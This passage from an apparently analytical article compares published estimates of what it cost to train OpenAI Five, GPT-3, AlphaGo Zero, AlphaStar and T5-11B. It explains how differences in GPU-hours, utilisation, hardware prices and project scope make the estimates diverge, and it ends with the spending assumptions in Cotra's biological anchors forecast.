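| Optimisation FLOP at Cotra's price, whole system | $0.36 million | $1.8 million |
| GPU-hours at $0.43, whole system | $0.97 million | $5.0 million |
| GPU-hours at $1.46, whole system | $3.3 million | $17 million |

The costs in the FLOP-based rows are too low for the hardware that OpenAI seems to have used. Cotra's price is based on a V100 running efficiently. A P100 at $1.46 an hour and 5.3 trillion FLOP per second delivers 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar, about a ninth of Cotra's figure.

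The higher GPU price better fits OpenAI's statement that processors and GPUs took equal shares of the cost. Rerun used 51,200 processors for its games. If these were virtual processors at the preemptible rate assumed for AlphaStar, they cost $0.96 million, almost the same as the 512 GPUs at $1.46 an hour. At $0.43 an hour, the GPUs would have cost only $0.29 million. Still, $17 million is best read as an upper limit, because a customer of this size is unlikely to have paid list price for ten months.

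Even the $5.0 million estimate for OpenAI Five is slightly more than AlphaStar's $4.8 million, so OpenAI Five was probably more expensive for somebody renting from Google, although it took fewer operations. Its GPUs were older and did fewer operations per dollar than DeepMind's TPUs, a difference that FLOP totals don't show.

### What counts as one run

The cost of OpenAI Five also depends on where the run begins. Over the ten months, OpenAI kept changing the network, its inputs and the game's rules, partly because the makers of Dota 2 released new versions. Restarting each time would have been too slow and expensive, so OpenAI developed a technique it called surgery, which carries the trained parameters over into a changed network. When OpenAI added a new input, for example, it set the new connections to zero, so that the network played exactly as before and gradually learned to use the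 input. In August 2018 it doubled the size of the main layer in a similar way, raising the parameter count from 44 million to 157 million.

OpenAI performed more than twenty of these operations and describes the ten months as a single training run. That run produced the system that beat the champions, so it qualifies as the final training run, but it also includes a great deal of trial and error. OpenAI could not afford separate experiments, so it tried new settings on the main agent and kept or reversed them depending on the result. Another developer would have run such tests separately and left them out of the published total.

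Rerun is closer to what "final training run" means for other systems. It used the finished design from the start, took a fifth of the computing that the ten-month run did, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It cost between $1 million and $3.3 million, based on the GPU-hour estimates. However, OpenAI could not have trained Rerun first, because its design came out of the ten-month run.

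The costs of AlphaStar's training runs are easier to separate. According to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post, from October 2019, the final league started only with agents trained on human games and took nothing from earlier experiments. The January league was therefore a separate run, and its cost counts toward the project's total rather than the final run's.

For this reason, Berner and colleagues warn readers to take their total for OpenAI Five "with a large grain of salt." If OpenAI had restarted training after each of twenty surgeries, and each restart had needed as much computing as Rerun, the project would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days. By the usual convention, OpenAI would have reported only the 150 petaflop/s-days used by the final run.

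## GPT-3: from under $1 million to more than $4 million

OpenAI published the number of operations it took to train its language model GPT-3, so estimators agree on that number but disagree about how fast the GPUs ran and what each GPU cost per hour. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for the final training run is $0.7 million, and the best-known figure, from the cloud company Lambda, is $4.6 million. At the speed OpenAI measured, the hardware cost about $2 million, and renting the GPUs at $1.00 to $1.50 an hour each would have cost between $3.5 million and $5.3 million.

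### Six operations per parameter

GPT-3 is the largest of eight models that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe. It has 174.6 billion parameters, usually rounded to 175 billion, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. At six operations per parameter for each token, the total is:

174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens × 6 ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

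That is slightly less than AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run took. The rule that failed for AlphaStar works here, because GPT-3 uses each parameter once per token. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares each token with earlier ones. Brown and colleagues put attention at less than 10% of the total for the models they analysed. GPT-3 has 96 layers, represents each token as 12,288 numbers and compares it with at most 2,048 others. With those dimensions, attention adds less than 3%.

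The GPT-3 paper gives no price and no number of GPUs, only that OpenAI used V100s on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. OpenAI had tried to remove passages from the training text that also appeared in the tests it planned to use, but a bug left some of them in. The paper mentions the cost of the run only as the reason OpenAI did not retrain the model after this mistake.

### Lambda's price

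Lambda rents out GPUs over the internet. In June 2020, its chief science officer, Chuan Li, worked out what GPT-3 would cost to train there. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, imagined a single V100 doing the whole job at 28 trillion FLOP per second:

- 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 28 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 11.2 billion seconds, or 355 years
- 355 years × 8,760 hours a year × $1.50 an hour ≈ $4.66 million

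Li estimated that training GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million on Lambda's own service, which Li called the lowest-priced GPU cloud on the market. Lambda stood to gain from that comparison. The estimate is not what OpenAI paid, since OpenAI trained the model on Microsoft's machines. Li was still waiting for OpenAI to describe those machines in more detail.

The distinction soon got lost. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, wrote that Lambda had suggested GPT-3 "cost over $4.6 million to train". (The article also gives the model's parameter count as 175 million instead of 175 billion.) Li was more careful, calling the calculation "extremely simplified" in an interview for TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy*.

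One simplification is to ignore that no single GPU could have held the model. At four bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 700 gigabytes, and the largest GPU memory at the time was 48 gigabytes. OpenAI had to divide the network among many chips, which slows training.

The speed of 28 trillion FLOP per second was also a guess. Li put the V100's peak speed at 112 trillion when it uses its tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers at once. Without them, the chip reaches 14 trillion with standard 32-bit numbers. Li doubled that figure to allow for 16-bit numbers and left the tensor cores out because programs gained much less from them in practice than the data sheet indicated.

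### The speed OpenAI measured

That guess was a good one. In February 2021, OpenAI gave the measured speed to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at Google, who were studying the energy use of large models. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports it as 24.6 trillion FLOP per second for each V100. The paper uses a peak of 125 trillion, for a faster version of the chip, which makes the utilisation 20%. Four of Google's language models in the same study ran at 28% to 39% of the peak speed of their TPUs, so OpenAI's utilisation was fairly low.

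The measured speed gives the GPU time directly:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 24.6 trillion FLOP per second ÷ 3,600 ≈ 3.55 million GPU-hours

Patterson and colleagues also list 10,000 V100s running for 14.8 days, which gives the same 3.55 million hours. This does not independently confirm the total, because they took the 10,000 from an Nvidia press release and calculated the number of days from the operation count. OpenAI may well have used fewer GPUs for longer, since it had only part of Microsoft's cluster. With 5,000 GPUs, the run would have taken about a month and cost the same to rent.

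Other estimators got the speed badly wrong. In an extreme case, *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy used in training, assumes 130 trillion FLOP per second, slightly more than the peak that Patterson and colleagues use. This gives 27,956 GPU-days, or 0.67 million GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the real number. At Lambda's rate, GPT-3 would then have cost $1.0 million.

### Why Epoch AI's estimates are lower

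In January 2023, Epoch AI published two estimates of GPT-3's training cost, both based on the purchase price of GPUs. The lower one, like the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, uses the average price of all GPUs on the market. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every two and a half years, and by May 2020 it had reached about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, GPT-3's training run cost $0.7 million.

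This is too low for the chips OpenAI used. The average includes graphics cards made for gamers, while Nvidia charges a premium for data-centre GPUs such as the V100. Epoch AI's other estimate uses the V100's own price, about $9,030. Spread over two years, that price comes to $0.52 an hour for each GPU, which puts the cost of the run at $1.1 million.

Lambda's estimate is 4.1 times as high as this second one, and two differences explain the whole gap. Lambda charged $1.50 an hour instead of $0.52, which makes its estimate 2.9 times as high. It also assumed 25% utilisation instead of 35%, which multiplies the estimate by another 1.4.

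The measured speed shows that Lambda's estimate of utilisation was more accurate than Epoch AI's. OpenAI reached 22% of the 112 trillion FLOP per second that Epoch AI took as the V100's peak. Correcting the utilisation raises Epoch AI's cost estimate from $1.1 million to $1.8 million at the same hourly price.

The table shows what GPT-3 costs for each assumed speed and hourly price. The $1.00 column uses the V100 rent that Cotra assumed.

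| Speed of each V100, in trillion FLOP per second | GPU-hours | At $0.52 an hour | At $1.00 an hour | At $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (*Carbontracker*) | 0.67 million | $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $1.0 million |
| 39 (Epoch AI) | 2.2 million | $1.1 million | $2.2 million | $3.3 million |
| 28 (Li) | 3.1 million | $1.6 million | $3.1 million | $4.7 million |
| 24.6 (measured) | 3.55 million | $1.8 million | $3.5 million | $5.3 million |

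Cotra's usual conversion rate of 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives a cost of $2.6 million for GPT-3. This is lower than the $3.5 million in the table because the rate assumes that a V100 runs at about 27% of its peak, while OpenAI achieved 20%. The $2.6 million is about 2.4 times what the same rate gives for AlphaStar.

### Which hourly price to use

Even with a measured speed, the cost estimate depends on the hourly price. Epoch AI argued that estimates like Lambda's are at least twice what a developer pays, because they use on-demand prices and large customers get discounts. But Lambda's price of $1.50 an hour may already include such a discount, since Li describes it as the lowest price Lambda could find for a three-year reservation.

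The $0.52 is closer to the cost of owning a V100, but it leaves out the rest of the server, the network between servers and any time the hardware stands idle.

OpenAI did not own the chips, so their purchase price is better evidence of what the run cost Microsoft than of what it cost OpenAI, which depended on what Microsoft charged. If Cotra was right that large companies paid a third to a half of the rents in the 2020 forecast, OpenAI paid between $1.2 million and $1.8 million. Lambda's price is better evidence of what an outsider would have paid.

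Epoch AI doubled all the estimates it based on actual GPU prices. For GPT-3, this raised $1.1 million to a best guess of about $2.2 million, with a 90% range from $0.4 million to $11 million. The doubling was a rough judgement, but the result is close to the cost calculated from the measured speed once electricity is included.

Even the uncorrected estimate of $1.1 million made GPT-3 the most expensive system yet among those that Epoch AI could match to a particular Nvidia GPU. The previous record, $0.3 million for a Google translation system from September 2016, had lasted about three and a half years. The comparison leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained on TPUs.

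### Electricity

OpenAI also measured the run's power draw. Each V100, together with its share of the server, used 330 watts on average, and cooling and other overheads in the data centre added 10%. This comes to 1,287 megawatt-hours over the full run.

Epoch AI priced this electricity at $0.13 a kilowatt-hour, the average US price in 2020, and got $167,000, or less than five cents per GPU-hour. Data centres can usually buy electricity more cheaply than the average customer, so the real bill was probably smaller.

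The $1.8 million hardware cost excludes electricity, which brings it to about $2.0 million. Cloud prices already include electricity, so adding it to them would count it twice. The energy figure doesn't independently confirm the length of the run, because Patterson and colleagues calculated it from the same GPU-hours.

### Servers, experiments and staff

The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues accounts for the hardware more fully, starting with a 2018 price of $11,458 for a V100 with 32 gigabytes of memory. Adding the server multiplies the cost per chip by 1.69, and adding the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, for a total of about $23,800. By early 2020, when OpenAI probably trained GPT-3, this equipment would have lost a little over 40% of its value under the study's depreciation rule. The remaining value falls by about $0.50 per chip for each hour of use, so 3.55 million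 GPU-hours cost $1.8 million before electricity.

The simpler price of $0.52 gives almost exactly the same result, but only because leaving out the servers and the network lowers the estimate about as much as writing off the chip faster raises it. Cottier and colleagues allow for the true cost to be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times the central value of any one estimate of this kind. For GPT-3, including electricity, that range is roughly $0.6 million to $8 million.

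Buying a cluster of 10,000 GPUs outright, at $23,800 each, would have cost about $240 million, more than a hundred times the cost of using it for two weeks.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs from cloud prices, and some of these estimates had already appeared in Stanford University's annual AI Index for 2024. The Index's estimate for GPT-3 is about $4.3 million, or roughly $1.20 for each of the 3.55 million GPU-hours. That rate is lower than Lambda's hourly price, even though OpenAI's partner Microsoft was not a discount provider. The researchers used prices for a three-year commitment where they could, because quotes they requested from cloud companies suggested that these were closest to what a large customer would negotiate.

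They estimate an amortised hardware cost of $4 million for the whole development of GPT-3. This happens to be close to the cloud price of the final run, but it also covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. The estimate uses their central assumption that a project takes 2.2 times as much compute as its final run. Dividing $4 million by 2.2 gives $1.8 million again.

There is little direct evidence of that multiple for GPT-3. The seven smaller models in OpenAI's paper took about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, 14% as much as the largest one, so the multiple is at least 1.14. Cottier and colleagues think it was almost certainly higher, because that figure leaves out failures and other experiments. They based their choice of 2.2 mainly on what other developers had reported about later models.

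Staff costs add substantially to the total. Across the four models in the study, hardware made up between 47% and 64% of the full development cost. If GPT-3 falls within that range, developing it cost between $6.3 million and $8.5 million. The staff cost is especially uncertain because much of it consists of company shares, and the value of OpenAI shares in 2020 is hard to estimate.

### The figure of $12 million

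A figure of $12 million for GPT-3 also circulates, usually without a derivation. OpenAI's paper gives no price. Over 3.55 million GPU-hours, $12 million is $3.38 an hour, more than twice Lambda's rate. That could be a larger cloud company's on-demand price, since Lambda presented itself as the cheapest. If so, the figure is based on another list price, which a customer who needed millions of GPU-hours probably wouldn't have paid.

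A calculation from late 2022 also put OpenAI's actual cost for the final run at $12 million, with a 90% range from $5 million to $33 million. The bottom of that range is close to Lambda's figure. At the measured speed, a cost of $12 million still requires a rate of more than $3 an hour, so it is probably too high. It would be less surprising as the cost of the whole project, although it is still above the $6.3 million to $8.5 million implied by the 2024 study.

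### What it cost to build GPT-3 again

By 2022, other developers had trained models of the same size, and two of them left better records of their spending than OpenAI did. Meta's OPT-175B, from May 2022, was an attempt to replicate GPT-3. According to its researchers' log, the final run took 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost $2,500 an hour, which comes to $1.98 million. The researchers put the total cost, including other work, at roughly twice that much.

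Cottier and colleagues used this record to test their methods. Their cloud-price estimate for OPT-175B was $1.5 million, 25% too low, and their amortised estimate was $0.7 million, 65% too low. If their estimates for GPT-3 were off by the same proportions, training GPT-3 cost about $5.6 million by either method. But the hourly rate in Meta's log may be approximate, and the same error does not appear for the other model.

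That model is BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and came from BigScience, an international research collaboration. BigScience had a computing grant of about €3 million. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, so its share of the grant was about $1.2 million. The cloud-price estimate for the run was much higher, at $2.0 million, and the amortised estimate was slightly lower, at $0.8 million to $0.9 million. Two cases with conflicting results don't justify a correction to the GPT-3 figures.

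The cost of training a model of this size fell quickly. BLOOM's run took 1.16 million GPU-hours, a third of GPT-3's total. OPT-175B and BLOOM ran on Nvidia's A100, which has two and a half times the V100's peak speed and cost only about 30% more when it was new. BigScience also reached 48% utilisation, compared with OpenAI's 20%. A cost of $1.2 million to $2.0 million in 2022 is therefore compatible with a much higher one in 2020, and we can't use it to determine which estimate for GPT-3 is right.

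A developer who only wanted to match GPT-3's performance could by then have spent even less. In March 2022, DeepMind published a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens. According to the formula, a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would predict text as well as GPT-3 does:

15 billion parameters × 1.17 trillion tokens × 6 ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

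This is a third of the operations OpenAI used for GPT-3. If OPT-175B took about as many operations as GPT-3, the smaller model would have cost about $0.7 million to train at Meta's cost per operation. Training it would also have required about four times as much text as OpenAI used.

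## Why estimates of the same run differ

The table below compares the main estimates for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar, GPT-3 and T5-11B, the 11-billion-parameter version of a language model that Google published in October 2019. Sharir, Peleg and Shoham of AI21 Labs estimated T5's cost in *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) estimates GPT-3's cost at cloud prices. Epoch AI's current cost table, which spreads the price of the hardware over its working life, gives the lowest figure for three of the four runs.

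| Run | Estimator | Year | Method | Cost | Dollars of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Huang | 2018 | TPU-hours at list price | $35.4 million | 2018 |
| | Cotra and Davidson | by 2023 | FLOP ÷ FLOP per dollar | $2.8 million | not stated |
| | Epoch AI | 2023 | FLOP, average GPU purchase price | $1.5 million | 2020 |
| | Epoch AI, current table | 2025 or later | amortised hardware and energy | $0.6 million | 2023 |
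| AlphaStar | The Register | 2019 | TPU-hours at list price | $3.24 million | 2019 |
| | Cotra | 2020 | FLOP ÷ FLOP per dollar | $1.08 million | 2020 |
| | Epoch AI, current table | 2025 or later | amortised hardware and energy | $0.1 million | 2023 |
| GPT-3 | Li | 2020 | GPU-hours at Lambda's price | $4.6 million | 2020 |
| | Stanford HAI | 2024 | GPU-hours at cloud price | $4.3 million | adjusted, year not stated |
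| | Epoch AI, current table | 2025 or later | amortised hardware and energy | $2 million | 2023 |
| | Epoch AI | 2023 | FLOP, V100 purchase price | $1.1 million | 2020 |
| | Epoch AI | 2023 | FLOP, average GPU purchase price | $0.7 million | 2020 |
| T5-11B | Sharir, Peleg and Shoham | 2020 | list price | over $1.3 million | 2020 |
| | Epoch AI, current table | 2025 or later | amortised hardware and energy | $0.08 million | 2023 |

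The highest estimate is 59 times the lowest for AlphaGo Zero, 32 times for AlphaStar, 6.6 times for GPT-3 and at least 16 times for T5-11B. If Epoch AI's current table is excluded, the ratio falls to 24 for AlphaGo Zero and 3 for AlphaStar. Inflation explains very little of the difference, since US prices rose only about a fifth between 2018 and 2023.

Epoch AI's researchers produced eight of the fourteen estimates, including the one that Stanford published. Because those eight are not fully independent, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

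The gap between two estimates depends on how much computing each estimator counted and what price each put on a unit of it. Multiplying the ratio of the computing amounts by the ratio of the unit prices gives the ratio between the estimates.

| Run | Estimates compared | Total ratio | Due to the amount | Due to the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | $35.4 million and $1.5 million | 24 | 4 | 5.9 |
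| AlphaStar | $3.24 million and $0.1 million | 32 | 4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3 | $4.6 million and $1.1 million | 4.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| T5-11B | $1.3 million and $0.08 million | 16 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The price accounts for more of the gap than the amount in all four cases.

### Counting the computing

The estimates for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar differ by a factor of four because of a confusion between single TPU chips and boards of four chips. Huang probably used the price of a whole board for each chip.

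Epoch AI seems to make the opposite mistake with AlphaStar in its current table, probably by counting DeepMind's 384 boards as 384 chips. The table appears to follow the 2024 method of Cottier and colleagues, who value a third-generation TPU at $5,276, or about $10,600 with its share of the server and network. By the time DeepMind trained AlphaStar, the equipment would have lost about a third of that value. The rest fell by about $0.27 per chip for each hour of use, and electricity adds a cent or two. At that rate, the 44-day league cost about $0.45 million on 1,536 chips, or $0.11 million on 384. Only the lower figure rounds to the table's $100,000.

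The table's FLOP total for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10²⁰, is also surprising, because Epoch AI had earlier named the model as one of the first two to pass 10²³. The new total matches the compute for training the network on finished games, for 6.3 billion positions at three times 34 billion FLOP each. It leaves out the self-play, which took about 500 times as much compute. Dividing the table's total by the FLOP per dollar in Epoch AI's 2023 study would give a training cost of $3,000.

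The $600,000 in the same row must therefore come from a count of chip-hours. By the 2024 method, a two-year-old first-generation TPU cost about $0.20 an hour, so $600,000 pays for roughly 3,000 of them over 40 days. Buying 3,000 new ones, with servers and networking, would have cost about $33 million. That is close to the $35 million that Hassabis reportedly gave as the cost of the hardware, but the price of a TPU is so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence.

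Estimates based on chip-hours can also be too high if they assume that a run used its peak number of chips throughout. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI Five at $4 million and Rerun, the smaller run that followed it, at $300,000. OpenAI Five therefore cost about 13 times as much in the table, but it took only five times as many operations. It used between 480 and 1,536 GPUs over ten months. Charging for all 1,536 throughout would give about 11 million GPU-hours, 16 times Rerun's total, which could explain the cost ratio given how coarsely the table rounds. The run probably took closer to 3.5 million GPU-hours.

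Epoch AI's 2023 study used a utilisation of 35% for all 124 systems, halfway between the 30% its own guide recommended for language models and the 40% it recommended for other systems. Developers had reported values from 20% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. Using 35% instead of either extreme would change a cost estimate by less than a factor of two, so utilisation can't explain the largest gaps between estimates.

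### Purchase price and rent

In the 2023 study, Ben Cottier spreads a chip's purchase price over two years of use. This method counts only the chip, not electricity, the rest of the server or the network that connects the servers.

The 2024 study includes these costs and charges the run for the value the equipment loses during it. Where the researchers couldn't find the chip-hours, they calculated them from the FLOP total and the speed of the hardware. On average, chips made up only 44% of the resulting cost, other server components 29%, networking 17% and electricity 9%.

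In 2023, Cottier guessed that electricity and other hardware would each add 20% to the cost of the chips. These shares show that the guess about electricity was right, but that the other hardware cost about as much as the chips themselves. The earlier method's short two-year chip life partly offset this underestimate. For a new chip, it gives an hourly charge about 1.5 times as high as the 2024 rule does, and the difference grows as the chip ages.

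The 2024 study's cloud-price method uses only chip-hours and a rental price. For each model, the researchers looked for the price that the developer's most likely cloud provider charged around when the developer would have obtained the hardware. They used Google Cloud prices for Google's labs, for example, and Microsoft prices for OpenAI. They had 90 rental prices from 2015 to 2023, and when none matched exactly, they used one for a nearby date or a similar chip.

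Cloud prices gave costs about twice as high as the amortised method on average, but the gap depends heavily on the kind of chip. Stanford's report uses cloud prices for several models that Epoch AI's current table lists at amortised cost. For four models trained on Nvidia GPUs (RoBERTa Large, GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-4), the cloud estimate is 1.6 to 2.2 times the amortised one. For three Google models trained on TPUs, the ratio is 4.1 for PaLM, 6.4 for Gemini Ultra and 6.6 for LaMDA. Epoch AI may have revised some of its chip-hour figures between the two publications, and its table rounds most costs to one digit, but neither seems enough to explain such a consistent difference between GPUs and TPUs.

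The seller's profit probably explains why the amortised and rental estimates differ more for TPU runs than for GPU runs. The price of an Nvidia GPU includes Nvidia's margin, so both estimates include it. For a TPU, Cottier and colleagues used a value between the estimated cost of making the chip and the price of a comparable GPU, which leaves much of the seller's margin out of the amortised estimate but not the rental one. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar both ran on TPUs, so their estimates would be further apart than GPT-3's even if nobody had confused chips with boards.

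### List prices and prices paid

Google's discounts show that list prices overstate what a large developer pays. In August 2022, Google offered 37% off fourth-generation TPUs to customers who committed to renting them for one year, and 55% off to those who committed to three years. It had offered the same discounts on third-generation boards in July 2020. Cottier reasoned that Google presumably still made a profit at 55% off, so a run on Google's own machines must have cost Google less than 45% of the list price.

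The discount doesn't close the whole gap, as estimates for PaLM show. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies computing for AI, priced PaLM's training in three ways:

- Heim multiplied the hours that PaLM's TPUs ran by Google's rent and got $17 million.
- Converting the FLOP total to dollars at a rental price gave $23.1 million.
- Using Lambda's rent for Nvidia A100s in place of Google's for TPUs gave $9.2 million.

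One analyst using only rental prices thus got estimates that differ by a factor of 2.5. Reducing the highest by 55% gives $10.4 million, still more than three times the $3.2 million estimate in Epoch AI's 2023 study.

Part of that remaining difference arises because the lower estimates leave out some costs. The 2023 method omits more than half of what it costs to own and run a cluster. Both Epoch AI methods omit the data-centre building, its staff and maintenance, and the cost of chips standing idle between runs. A cloud company has to recover all of these costs from its customers, so the difference between rent and amortised cost isn't all profit.

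A discounted price can also produce an estimate that is too low, as it did in the 2024 study's cloud-price estimate for OPT-175B. Some developers may therefore have paid half of the list price or more. A lab that trained on its own company's chips, as DeepMind did, is much more likely to have paid less than half.

### The stated margins of error

Cottier put the 90% range for the 2023 method at 0.2 to 5 times the central estimate when the price of the actual GPU is known. The range reflects uncertainty in four inputs. The hardware price and the FLOP total could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, utilisation could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, and the chips might last between one and four years. Cottier drew 10,000 random combinations of these inputs and took the middle 90% of the results. Cottier states that the limits for each input are personal judgements.

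Cottier then considered whether the estimates were too high or too low on average. Large buyers probably paid about half the reported price for GPUs, and GPUs tend to get cheaper after release. Together, these two corrections would make the true cost 0.46 times the estimate. But some developers rented their chips from cloud companies with large margins, and the method omits electricity and other hardware. Correcting for these would double the cost. The corrections almost cancel, so Cottier's own analysis gave no reason to change the estimates.

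Even so, Cottier doubled the estimates because other people's were higher, and gave a 90% range from 0.4 to 10 times the original figure. Those higher estimates are for the price a customer would pay, so they are weak evidence about a developer's costs even after a discount.

The 2024 study is much more detailed but hardly more certain. Its 90% range for amortised cost is 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for GPUs and 0.2 to 5 times for TPUs. The extra detail about servers and electricity doesn't help much because the largest uncertainties are in chip-hours, which the researchers trusted only to within a factor of three, and TPU prices, which they trusted only to within a factor of four. The cost of buying a GPU cluster outright is easier to estimate, to within a factor of two, because it doesn't depend on the length of the run or the rate of depreciation.

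These ranges don't account for mistakes, such as leaving out some of the chips used in a run. Epoch AI's table lists AlphaStar's cost as $100,000, and the range for TPUs puts the upper end at $0.5 million, half of Cotra's estimate. Counting all 1,536 chips raises the upper end to more than $2 million, so the range includes Cotra's estimate.

### One run or the whole project

Published figures for T5-11B range from $80,000 to $10 million. Sharir, Peleg and Shoham estimated that a single training run cost "well above $1.3 million" at list price. They thought the whole project may have cost $10 million, assuming two or three runs of the large model and hundreds of runs of smaller ones. They said both figures had substantial error bars.

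Sharir and colleagues' estimate of $1.3 million for the single T5-11B run looks too high. Epoch AI's table lists a total of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for the run. A third-generation TPU board with a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP per second, running at 33% utilisation and renting for $8 an hour, performs about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. At that rate the run would have cost $0.53 million. A cost of $1.3 million would mean a utilisation of about 13%, well below what Google's language models usually achieved. Sharir and colleagues say only that they used information released by Google, so the source of the difference is unclear, but they may have counted more operations.

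The $10 million is 7.7 times the cost of one run at $1.3 million, or somewhat less if a run cost well over that. At $1.3 million each, two or three runs of the large model cost $2.6 million to $3.9 million, which leaves more than $6 million for the small ones. Cottier and colleagues put the same multiple at only 1.2 to 4. Their evidence includes an estimate that Meta used half as much computing for experiments as for training, which implies a multiple of 1.5. T5 may have needed more experiments than most models, because the paper that introduced it compared a wide range of training methods. But a multiple of more than 7 is still high, and it depends on a guess about how many runs Google made.

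For smaller models, the whole project can cost an even larger multiple of a single run. Sharir and colleagues put one run at $2,500 to $80,000 for versions of BERT, an earlier Google language model, and the whole project at 20 times as much, because they assume two configurations with ten runs each. Few developers could afford twenty runs that cost millions of dollars each. They can test their choices on small models first, as Sharir and colleagues recommend, so experiments tend to take a smaller share of the total as the final run grows. Applying a multiple from 2018 models to GPT-3 would therefore overstate its project cost.

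The entire range for T5-11B, a factor of 125, breaks down like this:

| From | To | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 million | $0.53 million | 6.6 | list price instead of amortised cost |
| $0.53 million | $1.3 million | 2.5 | more operations or lower utilisation |
| $1.3 million | $10 million | 7.7 | whole project instead of one run |

Only the factor of 2.5 is a disagreement about how much work the final run took and how efficiently the chips did it.

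The $10 million still excludes salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for other models from the number of contributors a paper listed. They assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of a full-time job on the model and that a full-time researcher cost about $330,000 a year, including equity. Staff made up 29–49% of the development cost with equity included, and 19–33% without it. With equity included, hardware made up 47–64%. Their central estimate was that experiments and the final run together cost 2.2 times as much in hardware as the final run alone. On these figures, the full development cost was 3.4 to 4.7 times the hardware cost of the final run, which is a larger difference than most of those between estimates of GPT-3's final run.

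### What remains in dispute

The estimates are much closer when they measure the same cost. In the table below, the left column shows what an outsider would have paid to rent the chips at public prices, and the right column shows what the run cost the developer. Both columns cover only the final run and correct the likely errors about chips and boards.

| Run | Outsider at public prices | Developer |
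|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | about $9 million | $0.6 million to $2.8 million |
| AlphaStar, TPUs only | $3.2 million | $0.45 million to $1.1 million |
| GPT-3 | $4.6 million to $5.3 million | $1.2 million to $2.6 million |
| T5-11B | about $0.5 million | about $0.08 million |

The difference between the columns isn't a disagreement, because a stranger who rents at public prices pays more than the developer did.

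The ranges in the right-hand column reflect real disagreements about how fast a chip loses its value, how much it cost Google to make a TPU and how large a discount a big customer could get. For AlphaGo Zero, the highest estimate is still nearly five times the lowest. Google's hardware accounts would settle these questions, as would the terms on which Microsoft supplied OpenAI in the case of GPT-3.

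## The starting figure in the biological anchors report

Cotra's spending forecast starts in 2025 at $1 billion, in 2020 dollars, so no 2020 cost goes into it directly. To reach that figure, Cotra treated AlphaStar, at $1 million, as the most expensive run in a published paper, added a guess about unreleased runs, and assumed that spending would double about every six months until 2025.

### What the $1 billion does in the model

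For 2025, Cotra's original model assumes that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the affordable compute is:

$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

In 2025, $1 billion would buy about 3,000 times AlphaStar's total computation, but far less than Cotra thought a transformative model would need. For the hypotheses in which the model has roughly the computing power of a human brain, Cotra's median estimates range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, depending on how much experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. Even the lowest of these medians is 25,000 times what $1 billion would buy in 2025, so most of the forecast depends on how spending grows from that level and how prices and algorithms change afterwards.

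Cotra gave conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast along with the best guess. In the conservative version, spending in 2025 is $300 million, according to Hadshar.

All of these figures refer to the largest run anyone has completed, even if it is not publicly known. Cotra expected a "non-trivial delay" between the first run of a given size and the first published one. This makes the forecast harder to check, because a company that keeps a model to itself has no reason to report how many chips it used.

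### From $1 million to $1 billion

Cotra argues for the 2025 figure in Part 4 of the report, which Hadshar quotes at length. Cotra put AlphaStar at about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and guessed that the largest run for an unreleased or proprietary model was already 2 to 8 times larger and cost $2 million to $8 million. Cotra gave the language models behind Google Assistant and Google Translate as examples. The quoted passage includes no chip count or FLOP total for either, so the range is a judgement about what companies were probably doing in private.

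Cotra then thought it "quite likely" that somebody would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Cotra wrote that reaching the next figure, the $1 billion for 2025, would require spending on the largest run to double about every six months.

The table below shows whether that claim holds for four starting points. The $4 million figure is the middle of the range for unreleased runs, twice the low end of $2 million and half the high end of $8 million.

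| Starting point | Growth needed to reach $1 billion | Doubling time needed | January 2025 spending if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million in January 2020 | 1,000-fold | 6.0 months | $1.0 billion |
| $4 million in July 2020 | 250-fold | 6.8 months | $2.0 billion |
| $20 million at the end of 2020 | 50-fold | 8.5 months | $5.1 billion |
| $80 million at the end of 2021 | 12.5-fold | 9.9 months | $5.1 billion |

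The doubling times are based on spending reaching $1 billion at the start of 2025. If spending reached that level at the end of 2025 instead, the doubling times would range from 7.2 months in the top row to 13.2 months in the bottom row.

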